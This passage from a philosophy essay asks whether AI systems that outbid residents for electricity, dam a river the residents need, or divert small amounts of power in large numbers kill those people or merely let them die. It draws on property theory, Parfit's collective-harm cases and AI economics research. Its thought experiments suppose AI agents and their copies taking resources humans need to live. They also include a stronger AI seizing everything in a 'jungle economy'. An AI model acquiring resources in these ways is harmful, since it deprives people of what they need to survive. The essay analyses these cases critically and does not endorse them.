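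The right seems to leave the electricity with the seller until someone takes it. On Woollard's account, the residents' need can't make the electricity theirs, but it may mean that the seller isn't entitled to stop them from taking it. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The storm wrecked the boat and injured the family, and a Vermont court allowed them to sue. The employee seems to have done harm, even though the dock belonged to his employer. Woollard could explain this by saying that the employee interfered with the family's boat, but that explanation would also cover cutting a resident's cable.

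One objection is that a right to take food whenever it was expensive would discourage merchants from bringing any to places that needed it. Requiring repayment and allowing people to take food only as a last resort partly answer this objection. A merchant who can expect to eventually receive a fair price has less reason to stay away, though he may doubt that starving people will ever be able to pay.

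### Cornering the market and the source of the money

The bidders so far have wanted to use the electricity. A bidder could instead try to corner the market, which means buying so much of a good that everyone else has to pay whatever he asks. Suppose a trader buys all the plant's output in advance at $0.20 and offers it to the residents at $2.00, leaving unused whatever he can't sell. He has no better use for the electricity than they do, and he profits only because they can't buy it elsewhere.

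John Locke discussed a merchant like this in *Venditio*, a short note from 1695. He thought a merchant could charge the market price for corn even in a town with a famine. But if the merchant held out for more than people could pay and some of them died because of it, Locke considered him guilty of murder. McMahan and Woollard would probably say the merchant let them die, because the corn was his. They could still judge him as harshly as Locke did, which is how McMahan judges parents who starve their baby.

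It also matters how the bidders got their money. Mill made an exception for people who win by fraud, treachery or force. If a bidder stole $3 a day from a resident who used to have $13, the resident would be unable to pay $12 because of the theft. The money belonged to the resident and was protecting him, so on Woollard's account the theft, followed by the winning bid, would be doing harm. Much the same could be said if a government taxed the residents to subsidise the bids against them.

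The residents may be in just as much danger if the money is earned fairly. If AI systems do the residents' jobs more cheaply, a resident's income might fall from $10 a day to $4, and he couldn't afford electricity even at the old price of $4.80. He would have lost in competition for both work and electricity, and by Mill's argument neither loss would wrong him.

### Economic models of competition with AI

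The economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, proposes modelling people and AI agents in the same way. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains that each is treated as an entity that uses scarce resources and contributes something to the economy. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had already suggested that such agents could multiply until they drove up the price of land and energy. People who lived by their labour might then be unable to afford what they needed, unless someone redistributed income to them.

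For comparison, Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) sets out the economy Thomas Malthus described. Output is Y = A F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labour. Technology hardly improves and the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. The population grows until one more worker produces only enough to stay alive. Land becomes very valuable, and the last worker is dispensable in purely economic terms.

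In the valley, replace land with the plant's 30 MW and workers with digital minds. Suppose an additional mind could earn $1.20 a day and hardware costs nothing. Creating more minds is profitable as long as the 2.4 kWh each one uses per day costs less than $1.20, so they multiply until electricity reaches $0.50 per kWh. This is one way the price in the auction could arise. At that price, the minds earn just enough to run, but a human who did the same work for the same pay would earn a tenth of the $12 he needed.

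In AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek says comparative advantage doesn't show that people will be able to trade on terms good enough to live on. People sometimes cite this principle, that even a less productive country can gain from trade, to argue that humans will always have work. Korinek answers that it shows only that both sides can gain from some exchange. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) has a bleaker result in its model of human and AI agents. If some AI agents are more powerful than everyone else, they bring the others no economic benefit in any equilibrium. That alone wouldn't starve anyone, but it would leave people without gains from trade to help pay rising prices.

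All of these models assume that people keep what they own. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) instead uses a "jungle economy", in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. If an AI system is stronger than every human and always benefits from having more, it ends up with all the resources. If it wants only a limited amount, people keep the rest. Owning the plant protects the residents from high prices, but it wouldn't stop a stronger agent from taking the plant.

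Economists' usual reason for ignoring pecuniary externalities may also fail when machines can copy themselves. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter, describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for humans or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers can't always tell them from the rest. Prices then no longer direct resources to where they are most useful, so the market is inefficient.

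These results follow from their assumptions, and nobody has yet been able to test them on an economy with AI agents of this kind. The Malthusian argument depends especially on a fixed supply. If builders can add power plants as quickly as minds can multiply, the price of electricity need not rise.

### Data centres and household electricity bills

Data centres, whether or not they house digital minds, offer some evidence about what happens when a large new buyer arrives. They used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, and researchers disagree about whether they have raised household bills.

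Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centres lowered average electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. A 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity reduced residential prices by about 0.4%. Much of what households pay covers fixed costs such as power lines, which new customers can share, and new power plants tend to be cheaper than the average existing one. To isolate the effect of data centres, Watten and colleagues used the length of highway that a 1947 plan gave each state, which predicts where data centres went but shouldn't otherwise affect electricity prices. The prediction is weak, although they used a test designed for that problem. They also warn that a shortage of new supply could reverse the effect. Watten told Fortune (2026) that bills could also rise if utilities build for data centres that never come, leaving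 fewer customers to pay for the new equipment.

Studies of wholesale prices, which utilities pay to generators, find increases. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) simulated the American grid hour by hour with and without data centres. They estimate that existing centres have raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average. By 2028 the increase could be about 20% with moderate construction, or 50% if companies build and heavily use everything they have proposed. For past years, the simulation holds the supply of power plants largely fixed, so it captures the effect of scarcity better than the savings from new plants that Watten and colleagues emphasise.

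The effect on households seems to have been small on average. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* describes a preliminary study of 385 data centres by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They estimate that centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh, about 4% of the increase in the areas they studied. That is about 4 cents a day for someone who used as much electricity as a valley resident. According to T&D World's *Load Growth Is Only One Piece of the Electricity Price Puzzle*, a Columbia University review found that residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, but attributed this mainly to other causes, such as ageing equipment and fuel costs. Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres, supported the review.

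A Cornell University study, published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026, found a larger burden. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 20% in California's southern Bay Area and by nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. The study also compared who caused spending on infrastructure across four large grids with who paid for it:

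| | Costs they caused in 2025 | Amount billed to them |
|---|---|---|
| Households | Just under $3.5 billion | More than $16 billion |
| Data centres | $8.25 billion | About $3 billion |

Poorer and rural households were hit hardest. Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that it became more common for households to spend more than 6% of their income on energy, and that this increase was 76% larger in rural areas than in cities.

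Much of this burden comes from how the grids divide the cost of new lines, not from outbidding. Each customer's share depends on how much electricity they used in the past, and a data centre that hasn't opened yet has used none, so existing customers pay for lines that the newcomer needs. Mill's defence of competition doesn't cover this, because the households are paying for someone else's supply rather than losing a contest for electricity.

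In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need. HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks* reports that a House of Representatives committee voted 52 to 0 in July for a bill that would require state regulators to consider ways of making data centres pay their own costs.

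## Taking unowned resources that people would have used

An unowned river has no seller, so whoever reaches it first can start using it without outbidding anyone. Suppose the turbines that supply the residents' 10 MW will wear out in two years. The residents plan to dam an untouched river that could generate another 10 MW, but the AI systems dam it first and use the power to run 100,000 more digital minds. The residents have no other source of power within reach, so all 10,000 of them die when the old turbines fail. The AI systems have taken nothing that the residents owned or even used.

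### Preventing a protection from forming

The river's power would have kept the cold from reaching the residents, so the AI systems have prevented a barrier from forming. Barry and Øverland treat preventing a barrier the same way as removing one, so on their account the AI systems enable the deaths.

Woollard mentions Barry and Øverland's example of someone who moves a rock to protect his own limb from a runaway cart. Moving the rock clears the way for a second cart, which kills someone else. Barry and Øverland call this plainly impermissible, but Woollard disagrees. Anyone who agrees with Barry and Øverland should also object to the dam, at least if the extra minds don't exist yet, because then nobody would lose anything as serious as a limb if the river were left to the residents.

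On Hanser's account, the AI systems prevent people from being saved, which is worse when the agent doesn't own the resources. This distinction is hard to apply here because the river belonged to nobody when the AI systems started building, but may have belonged to the systems by the time the residents died.

McMahan's test has a similar gap. If two strangers run for an abandoned net, each hoping to save a different person, the one who takes it first doesn't seem to kill the person the other wanted to save. Neither stranger provided the net, so McMahan's conditions don't explain why taking it is acceptable.

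Under Woollard's rule, an unclaimed natural resource counts as the agent's unless other people are obviously using it, as when residents heat their houses from a hot spring. So if AI systems take a resource that residents would have used but are not obviously using, they merely allow the residents to die, just as if they had refused to share a river they already owned.

### Claims to something not yet in use

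The residents wanted and needed the river, but that probably didn't give them a claim to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* notes that, intuitively, people can't acquire a thing by wanting it or concentrating hard on it, and that some physical engagement seems necessary. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a man was chasing a fox across unowned land when someone else killed it and carried it off. A New York court held that the chase alone had not made the fox his.

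Water law in much of the western United States gives more protection to people who plan to use a resource. The first person to use water has the strongest right to it, but if someone works diligently on a project and finishes it, their right can date back to their first steps towards it. Residents who began digging in March would then rank ahead of AI systems that began in June and finished sooner. Woollard's account could support the same conclusion, since a half-built dam gives the residents a relationship to the river that doesn't depend on need, though a drawing of a dam would give them a much weaker one.

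Machines would probably start digging before people did in most cases. Locke thought people came to own things by mixing their labour with them, but a machine's labour may take very little effort, and Nozick wondered whether people who made things effortlessly would have a weaker claim to what they made. A public body could prevent a race by allocating the river before anyone builds. If it had reserved the river for the residents, their claim wouldn't depend on acting first, and damming the river would be doing harm on Woollard's account.

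### First use, fences and damage

The AI systems could deprive the residents of the river without using all of it:

- They could generate 4 MW and fence off the rest of the river.
- They could ruin the river with waste from a mine, so that nobody can generate anything.

The unused part of the river behind the fence could supply 6 MW, enough for 6,000 residents. Nozick writes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that building a fence presumably makes someone the owner of only the fence and the land directly under it. Locke also thought that nobody could claim more than he could use before it spoiled. If the unused part of the river is still unowned, guards who keep the residents away from it are interfering with them, much like an army that closes the roads, rather than protecting the AI systems' property.

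Damage is harder to classify. Waste that poisons people who already drink from the river clearly harms them. But if nobody uses the river yet, then under Woollard's rule it seems to belong to the AI systems, even if they ruin it only to make sure the residents die. An English court took a different view of a similar act in *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707). A man had fired guns to scare wild ducks away from his neighbour's decoy pond, and the court allowed the neighbour to sue. The judge said there would have been no case if the man had lured the ducks to his own pond. Woollard could say that ruining the river is an especially bad way of allowing harm. She could also restrict her rule to agents who want to use the resource, though the rule would then depend partly on motive.

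### Locke's condition and the waterhole

Even someone who gets to a resource first may not be entitled to all of it. In 1689 Locke wrote that labour gives a person property in a thing at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. If the valley had ten equally good rivers, the AI systems could dam one and leave the residents as well off as before, but if it had only one, damming it would leave them with no river to use.

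Nozick describes an argument that the proviso, read strictly, rules out all permanent property. Suppose people claim rivers one at a time until Z arrives and finds none left. Y took the last river and made Z worse off, so Y's claim was invalid. But then X, who claimed a river just before Y did, left Y with nothing he could validly claim, so X's claim was invalid too. The same reasoning applies to everyone back to A, who claimed the first river.

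Nozick distinguishes two losses that someone else's claim can cause. You can lose the chance to acquire a thing, or you can lose the freedom you had to use it. The weaker proviso he adopts covers only the second loss. He also allows the appropriation if the appropriator compensates people enough that they are no worse off.

This version forbids anyone to claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The case of the dam is less clear, because the AI systems could say that the residents have lost only a chance to acquire the river. The residents can reply that they were free to put turbines in the river without owning it, and that they have now lost that freedom.

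Nozick's proviso can also limit a claim that was valid at first. If someone owns one waterhole among many and the others dry up, he may no longer charge what he likes for the water, though Nozick thinks the case would be different if he had taken special precautions to keep his from drying up. If the valley had two rivers, the AI systems dammed one, and a drought dried up the one the residents used, the proviso would limit what the AI systems could do with their river, even though they hadn't caused the drought.

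He insists that the owner never had a right to exclude people in those circumstances, not that a catastrophe overrides the right. If so, the proviso affects whether the AI systems kill the residents. On Woollard's account, refusing to share power merely allows harm when the power is your own. But the AI systems would have no right to keep the river from people who will die without it, so using force to keep them away would seem to be killing them.

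### Worse off than what?

Nozick admits that he hasn't settled what to compare people's situation with. *The demandingness of Nozick’s ‘Lockean’ proviso* distinguishes two readings. On the demanding reading, which Peter Vallentyne favours, the AI systems may not leave anyone worse off than they would be if this river had remained unowned. The residents would then have dammed it and lived, so the AI systems owe them the power or something equally good. On the lenient reading, the comparison is with a world that never had private property. That world might have been so poor that the valley had no turbines, and many of its residents might never have been born.

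The paper argues that Nozick meant the lenient reading, partly because the stricter one would forbid almost every claim to unowned resources. In one of its examples, a woman claims a forest and starts selling timber. The price falls and two established loggers lose money, yet it would be strange if she had to compensate them. The example is weaker than it looks, because Nozick separately excludes losses caused by ordinary competition.

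Both readings compare individuals one by one, so a large total gain can't make up for leaving someone below the baseline. The paper also argues that if animals have rights, there is no good reason to leave them out, and the same reasoning would apply to digital minds. If 100,000 existing minds will die without the river, the residents can't take all of it either without leaving those minds worse off than if it had stayed unowned. This objection doesn't apply to minds that don't exist yet.

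### What a more efficient user owes

The AI systems may say they make far better use of the river. They could mean that their dam generates more power or that they support more minds with the same power, and which one they mean matters a great deal to the residents.

Suppose the AI systems' dam would generate 15 MW and the residents' dam would have generated 10 MW. On the demanding reading of Nozick, the AI systems may take the river if they give the residents 10 MW, and they may keep the other 5 MW. Locke similarly argued that someone who grows more on ten enclosed acres than a hundred wild acres would yield has given ninety acres to mankind. But if both dams would generate 10 MW and the AI systems' only advantage is that they can support ten minds on a kilowatt, their efficiency produces nothing they can give the residents in exchange for the river.

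Other philosophers would set different terms:

- **No proviso.** In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), Vallentyne describes Jan Narveson's view that staking a claim or mixing in one's labour is enough. The AI systems would owe the residents nothing.
- **Sufficiency.** Fabian Wendt argues on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that people need sufficient resources to pursue projects of their own. Property rules must therefore leave everyone enough, which in the valley means at least 1 kW each. Beyond that, the AI systems could keep whatever they claimed.
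- **Equal shares.** Left-libertarians such as Vallentyne think that anyone who takes more than a fair share, such as an equal one, must pay the competitive value of the excess.
- **Mack's proviso.** In Mack (2009), in *The Self-Ownership Proviso*, the limit comes from people's ownership of themselves. Owners may not use their property in ways that severely disable other people's ability to act on the world. Leaving the residents to freeze would surely do so.

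Equal shares protect the residents only if few others have a claim. The river's 10 MW is worth $120,000 a day at the auction price of $0.50 per kWh, ignoring the cost of the dam. If the residents are the only claimants, each should receive $12 a day, just enough to buy the 24 kWh a resident needs. If the valley's 200,000 existing minds have equal claims, each resident's share falls to about 57 cents. Michael Otsuka, another left-libertarian, says an appropriator must leave enough for others to acquire shares that would let them live equally well. That would help the residents, since they need more power than a digital mind does to reach the same level of welfare.

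Each of these limits has critics. *Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* (2024) argues that Wendt's threshold doesn't fit the argument about projects that he bases it on. Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, finds Mack's proviso plausible but doubts that Mack can avoid using the natural world as a baseline as fully as he wants. *The self-ownership proviso* (2018), a critique of Mack and others, denies that self-ownership can support such a limit. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, accepts that nobody owns any natural resources under the Lockean proviso, a conclusion Nozick tried to avoid.

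G. A. Cohen objects in *Nozick on Appropriation* that Nozick rewards people for being first. He imagines two people who live off the same unowned land. One claims all of it, organises the work better and pays the second person slightly more than she got before. This satisfies Nozick's proviso even if the second person could have organised the work just as well and taken the larger gain herself. The residents could make the same objection about the extra 5 MW if they only needed another year to design a better dam.

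The residents' complaint would be much weaker if they had wanted the river only for boating. Nozick's examples of claims he would forbid involve water and a refuge from the sea, which people need to live. On Wendt's view, and probably on Mack's, the AI systems could take a river wanted only for boating without paying. Vallentyne would still require them to pay for anything beyond a fair share, because what they owe depends on the river's competitive value rather than on why the residents want it.

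### When someone owns every source

People can usually go elsewhere when someone claims one river, unless every river, field and well already has an owner. Locke discussed the enclosure of common land, which was controversial in his time. Between 1604 and 1914, more than 5,200 acts of Parliament enclosed just over a fifth of England. Much of that land had legal owners, but villagers had long grazed animals or gathered fuel on it, so fencing them out took away something they were using. On Woollard's account, that would be doing harm if their use gave them a say over the land.

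Residents born after the last river was claimed are in a different position because they never used the resources that were taken. A resident who owns nothing may have nowhere to plant a potato or collect rainwater without someone's permission, even if each owner can say that he is only keeping what is his. *The Problem of Property* (2024), on the freedom of people without property, includes the objection that unilateral appropriation eliminates everyone's joint claims. Nozick himself says that the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked person off it. Someone surrounded by other people's land seems to be in much the same position.

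The French socialist Charles Fourier thought that civilisation owed people a guaranteed minimum because it had taken away their freedom to gather, graze and hunt. Nozick replied that civilisation owed this only to people, if there were any, who had lost more than they gained from it. David Schmidtz argues that people who came after the resources were claimed have gained most of all, and points out that Americans today live decades longer than the settlers at Jamestown did.

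This defence depends on how an economy treats people who own nothing. Nozick says one benefit of private property is that it creates many employers, so nobody has to depend on a single one for work. If AI systems did all the work, people without property would lose that benefit. Nozick's belief that free markets won't violate his proviso is a claim about history, and an economy that didn't need human workers could prove it false.

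### Resources that no human would reach

The AI systems have a much better case for taking distant resources. Nozick imagines someone who finds a new medicinal substance in an out-of-the-way place and takes all of it. The finder leaves nobody worse off if nobody else would have found it, though the finder's claim might weaken as it becomes more likely that others would have. A probe that mines an asteroid no human could reach for ten thousand years is similar. The AI systems could run the 100,000 extra minds there, and the residents would keep their river. Vallentyne's view might still give people a share of the asteroid's value, since they don't need to be able to use the asteroid to be owed a share.

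On Woollard's account, AI systems would be doing harm if they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and darkened the Earth, because they would be taking light that people were already using. This holds even though the Sun is far away, nobody owns sunlight, and no human could have built the collectors.

It is also unclear how much a probe could claim. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out the larger claims, at least for states. It forbids national appropriation of the Moon and other celestial bodies by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use and occupation.

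Whether companies may own what they extract is more contested. A 2015 American law lets US citizens, including companies, own resources they obtain from asteroids, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. States that sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles from 2020, affirm that extraction isn't inherently national appropriation. The stricter 1979 Moon Agreement bars anyone from owning resources still in place, but the main spacefaring powers haven't ratified it.

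An AI-run American company could therefore own the metal it mined from an asteroid but not the asteroid. This distinction would make little difference if the company mined the whole asteroid. The 1967 treaty requires countries to use space for everyone's benefit, but it has no precise rule about leaving enough for others. It makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising their companies' activities in space, so a government could write such a rule into a mining licence.

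## Harm from many small diversions

A mining licence can stop one company from taking a whole asteroid, but a rule about leaving enough for others is harder to apply when each user takes very little. Suppose that 10,000 AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can each divert 1 kW from the residents' 10 MW. One diversion runs ten digital minds and takes 0.1 W from each of the 10,000 residents. In the earlier examples, each resident needed a full kilowatt. Suppose here that the residents die only if the supply falls to 600 W each, which takes 4,000 diversions. If 6,000 agents divert power, all the residents die, yet each agent can truthfully say that the residents would have died even without its diversion.

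### Parfit's torturers

Derek Parfit invented cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, each of a thousand torturers turns up the current on his own victim's machine a thousand times, in steps too small to feel. In another, each torturer presses a button that turns up every victim's machine by one step. The victims end up in the same agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

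The agents in the valley could likewise take their kilowatts in two ways. If each agent took one resident's whole supply, each would be responsible for one death. If each took 0.1 W from everybody, the residents would lose the same amount of power and the same people would die, but no resident's death could be traced to any particular agent.

Parfit thought the torturers still acted wrongly when they used the button. He proposed that an act that harms no one can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky asks what makes an act part of the set. An agent whose diversion changes nothing could say that only the other 5,999 diversions kill. Parfit offered further principles to settle which acts belong, but he later admitted that they left out the acts he wanted to include.

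Nefsky compares such acts to a man with the muscles of a two-year-old joining others to push a car uphill. His pushing makes no difference to the car or to the other people, so it is odd to call it his fair share of the work. She thinks the same difficulty arises for moral theories in which outcomes are not all that matters. A follower of Kant might say that the torturers treat their victim as a mere means, but it is unclear how a torturer does this if he adds nothing to the victim's suffering.

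### The chance of being the 4,000th

Shelly Kagan's answer is that people who can't tell whether their act will do harm should consider the chance that it will. An agent's diversion makes the difference between life and death if exactly 3,999 others divert. If the agent thinks that any number of others from 0 to 9,999 is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 10,000, and all 10,000 residents would die:

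1/10,000 × 10,000 deaths = 1 death

The agent should therefore expect to cause one death, just as if it had taken the whole kilowatt from a single house.

The result changes a great deal if the agent knows more about the others:

| What the agent believes about the 9,999 others | Chance of being the 4,000th | Expected deaths from its diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Any number is equally likely to divert | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
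| Each has an independent 40% chance of diverting | About 1 in 123 | About 81 |
| Each has an independent 50% chance of diverting | Almost none | Almost none |
| Exactly 3,999 will divert | Certain | 10,000 |
| Exactly 9,000 will divert | None | None |

The last row is awkward for Kagan because if every agent correctly expects at least 9,000 others to divert, none expects their own diversion to do harm, yet everyone in the valley dies.

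In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) criticises the appeal to expected harm on similar grounds. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), he argues that someone who knows about the buffers in a supply chain may be confident that a purchase is nowhere near the point where it would affect production. AI agents could know much more than shoppers do. If the agents act one at a time and each reads the valley's meters before acting, the first 3,999 know that their diversions won't kill anyone by themselves, while the 4,000th knows that its diversion will kill everyone. If they all act in the same second, they can't tell from the meters who else is about to act.

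The problem also assumes that all the residents die at exactly 600 W, but real people would differ. Suppose the frailest resident dies at 800 W, the hardiest at 400 W, and the others at levels spread evenly between. Every diversion from the 2,001st to the 6,000th would then kill two or three people. An agent would need to be very sure that its diversion fell outside that wide range before calling it harmless.

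Richard Yetter Chappell defends the appeal to consequences in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). He considers torturers who each gain a clear benefit by pressing a button that slightly increases pain. If the benefit outweighs the added pain, a consequentialist should accept both each press and the combined result. If it doesn't, no torturer should press the button. Likewise, a consequentialist who thinks ten minds are worth one expected death should accept both the single diversion and the loss of the whole valley. But this reasoning works only if each act adds some harm. When 9,000 others are certain to divert and everyone dies at 600 W, one more diversion adds none, so even a consequentialist who thinks the whole exchange terrible has no objection to that diversion.

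### Contributing without making a difference

Kagan's calculation works only if there is a point at which one more act does harm. The valley has such a point because the example stipulates it, but the torturers' dial may not. Kagan argues that some turn of the dial must change how the victim feels, because otherwise he would feel the same at the last setting as at the first. Nefsky replies that this doesn't follow. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing all of them does. The residents' discomfort might increase just as gradually. They are much colder at 700 W than at 1,000 W, but it is hard to believe that losing any particular tenth of a watt makes someone feel colder.

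In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell answers that either many of the acts each make a very small difference or a few of them each trigger a large one, and that the expected harm is about the same either way. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr thinks Nefsky exposes serious gaps in Kagan's argument but doesn't refute his conclusion. Gunnemyr argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind, even if nobody can find it.

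Nefsky herself thinks that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. She uses another of Parfit's cases, in which 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 men suffering from thirst in the desert. One pint gives each man too little water to notice. Roughly, she thinks that adding a pint can still help as long as the men might otherwise go thirsty partly because too few people gave. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she compares this to voting, where a voter can see her vote as real progress towards a candidate's victory without thinking that it will decide the election.

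If this view also covers harm, a diversion can contribute to the residents' deaths as long as it is made while they still have a chance of surviving because too few agents may divert. The 500th diversion would then count as contributing, even though it leaves everyone with 950 W, but a diversion made once the deaths were certain would not.

*What is the point of helping?* (2020) argues that if we have a reason to act in such cases, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies. It seems fair to ask why anyone should give up a pint of water for a contribution that won't change the outcome. But the question has less force when someone would be contributing to a killing. Most people wouldn't want to be one of a victim's killers, even if the victim would have died anyway.

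### Whether any agent kills

Sassan clearly kills his victim, even though a second assassin was ready to take over. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* adds a version in which the second assassin stands behind a bulletproof shield, so Sassan can't stop him. The victim will die whatever Sassan does, but Sassan still harms him by shooting him. If Woollard is right, an agent in the valley can't show that it hasn't killed anyone just by pointing out that the residents would have died anyway.

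This doesn't prove that the agent has killed them, because the cases differ. Sassan's bullet is in the victim's body, while the other assassin never fires. In the valley, 6,000 diversions contribute in the same way, and none would be enough by itself.

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test of causation fits this better. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. *Brian Hedden on consequentialism and collective action* (2020) applies the test to acts that are harmful only in large numbers. If 6,000 agents divert at the same moment and any 4,000 diversions would have killed the residents, then each diversion belongs to some group of exactly 4,000 that would have been too small without it. All 6,000 are therefore causes of the deaths. If the agents act one after another and the residents die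 as soon as the 4,000th diversion happens, only the first 4,000 diversions are causes.

Courts have reached similar conclusions about pollution. In *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881), a mill owner in Maryland sued a butcher whose slaughterhouse drained into his stream. Many other people also polluted the stream, and the butcher's share was small. The court held that this was no defence, and compared the polluters to people who each put one drop of poison in a cup.

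Someone who lets a person die is also a cause of the death in a broad sense, so being a cause isn't the same as killing. On Woollard's account, it matters whose power the agents divert. If it belongs to the residents, each agent takes 24 kWh from them every day, as much as one resident used to live on. The missing power is then part of the sequence that kills them, so each agent does harm. It sounds odd to say that each agent killed 10,000 people, and more natural to say that the agents together killed the residents. But the constraint on doing harm should apply to each agent either way.

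An agent might also contribute to the deaths without having had reason to expect them. Suppose it takes a kilowatt, reasonably believing that only ten others will, and thousands do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that almost everything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so a strict constraint on doing harm would require us to be as passive as possible. Unruh replies by limiting the constraint to behaviour that increases someone's risk beforehand. Under that limit, the agent that expected only ten others hasn't broken the constraint, but an agent with no idea how many others will join in has, because it adds 1 in 10,000 to every resident's risk of death.

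But an agent that knows 9,000 others will divert doesn't increase anyone's risk either, and neither does Sassan if the second assassin never misses. A rule that excused both would be too lenient. It seems better to excuse agents that couldn't foresee the deaths, and to hold responsible those that knew the residents would die and joined in.

### Many small withdrawals

Suppose instead that the agents own the generators, each has been giving the residents 1 kW, and 6,000 of them stop. On McMahan's and Woollard's accounts, each one withdraws its own aid and so lets the residents die. A further question is whether enough of these withdrawals could together count as a killing.

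It would be strange if they could. A single owner that stopped giving the whole 10 MW would only let the residents die on these accounts, and dividing the generators among 10,000 owners doesn't make stopping any worse. The same reasoning works in the other direction. If one agent would kill the residents by seizing their 10 MW, it can't avoid this by sending 10,000 helpers to take 1 kW each. So many small withdrawals add up to a large case of letting die, and many small seizures add up to a killing. (On Quinn's account both would be doing harm if each agent sends a command, and on Foot's both would be allowing it.)

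Small withdrawals can still be worse than one large withdrawal in another way, because they may come without warning. A provider that plans to end the whole supply can give the residents notice, but an owner that stops giving each of them 0.1 W may see no need to tell anyone. The residents might then learn that their supply is failing only when it is too late to replace it.

The two kinds of diversion could also occur together. Suppose 3,000 agents stop giving power of their own, which leaves each resident with 700 W, and another 1,000 steal power that belongs to the residents. Tort law generally holds a wrongdoer liable even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, so someone who strikes a man with a thin skull can't excuse himself by saying that the blow wouldn't have hurt anyone else. By the same reasoning, the thieves couldn't excuse themselves by saying that their thefts alone would have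 left everyone with a comfortable 900 W. On Woollard's account, the thieves do harm while the former donors merely allow it, even though the donors withdrew three times as much power as the thieves stole.

### Agents that coordinate and agents that don't

If the agents agreed beforehand to take the residents' power, they resemble a gang, and their separate shares matter less. Christopher Kutz argues that people act together when each intends to do his part in a shared project, and that each is then accountable for what they all do. In his example, one of two picnickers ruins a flower bed by spreading a blanket over it while the other is fetching drinks. The second picnicker did nothing wrong, but he may still owe the gardener an apology. Nefsky doubts that Kutz's account is enough to show that a torturer acted wrongly. The torturer might press the button only because someone pays him $50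 and he knows that it makes no difference, so he needn't intend to take part in torture. An agent that agreed to a plan to deprive the valley of power doesn't have this excuse.

Copies of one AI system could act alike without any agreement to do so. Suppose all 10,000 agents run the same software and follow the same policy in the same circumstances, so either all of them divert or none do. Then no single copy's choice ever decides whether the number of diversions reaches 4,000. The residents die if the other copies divert and live if they don't, whatever that one copy does. Kagan's calculation therefore assigns each copy zero expected deaths, although the policy kills 10,000 people.

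It is sensible to evaluate the policy, because whoever chooses it is in the same position as one agent deciding whether to take 10 MW. A shared policy also makes restraint easier, since under it each copy could divert with a probability of 30%. About 3,000 would do so, and the number would almost never come close to 4,000. The residents would live on roughly 700 W each, though the copies would still be taking power that wasn't theirs.

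Unrelated agents might all respond to the same price. If electricity is cheap on Monday night, 6,000 agents might each buy another kilowatt without anyone planning the result. Kahn, a political philosopher, calls such an outcome an aggregative harm, because it comes from separate acts that nobody intentionally coordinates. Woollard's account seems to imply that the buyers merely allow the deaths, since, like any bidder in an auction, they take nothing that belongs to the residents.

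Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, gives another reason to distinguish buyers from thieves. He says Australians buy meat much as Americans do, but Australian farmers generally treat animals less cruelly. The main causes of the cruelty in America are therefore producers' decisions and government policies rather than what shoppers buy. In the valley, the same purchases would kill nobody if the seller had kept back 10 MW for the houses. Budolfson suggests that the reason against an act depends on how essential harm is to it. Depriving the residents is essential to taking their power but not to buying electricity on an open market.

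The buyers may still have a duty to organise. Kahn argues that people who contribute to certain aggregative harms should work together to prevent them. Millions of drivers would find this difficult, but 10,000 AI agents could probably set up a shared register of diversions in seconds. If an agent could easily have checked such a register, it has little excuse for not knowing that it was the 4,000th buyer.

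### How many agents there are

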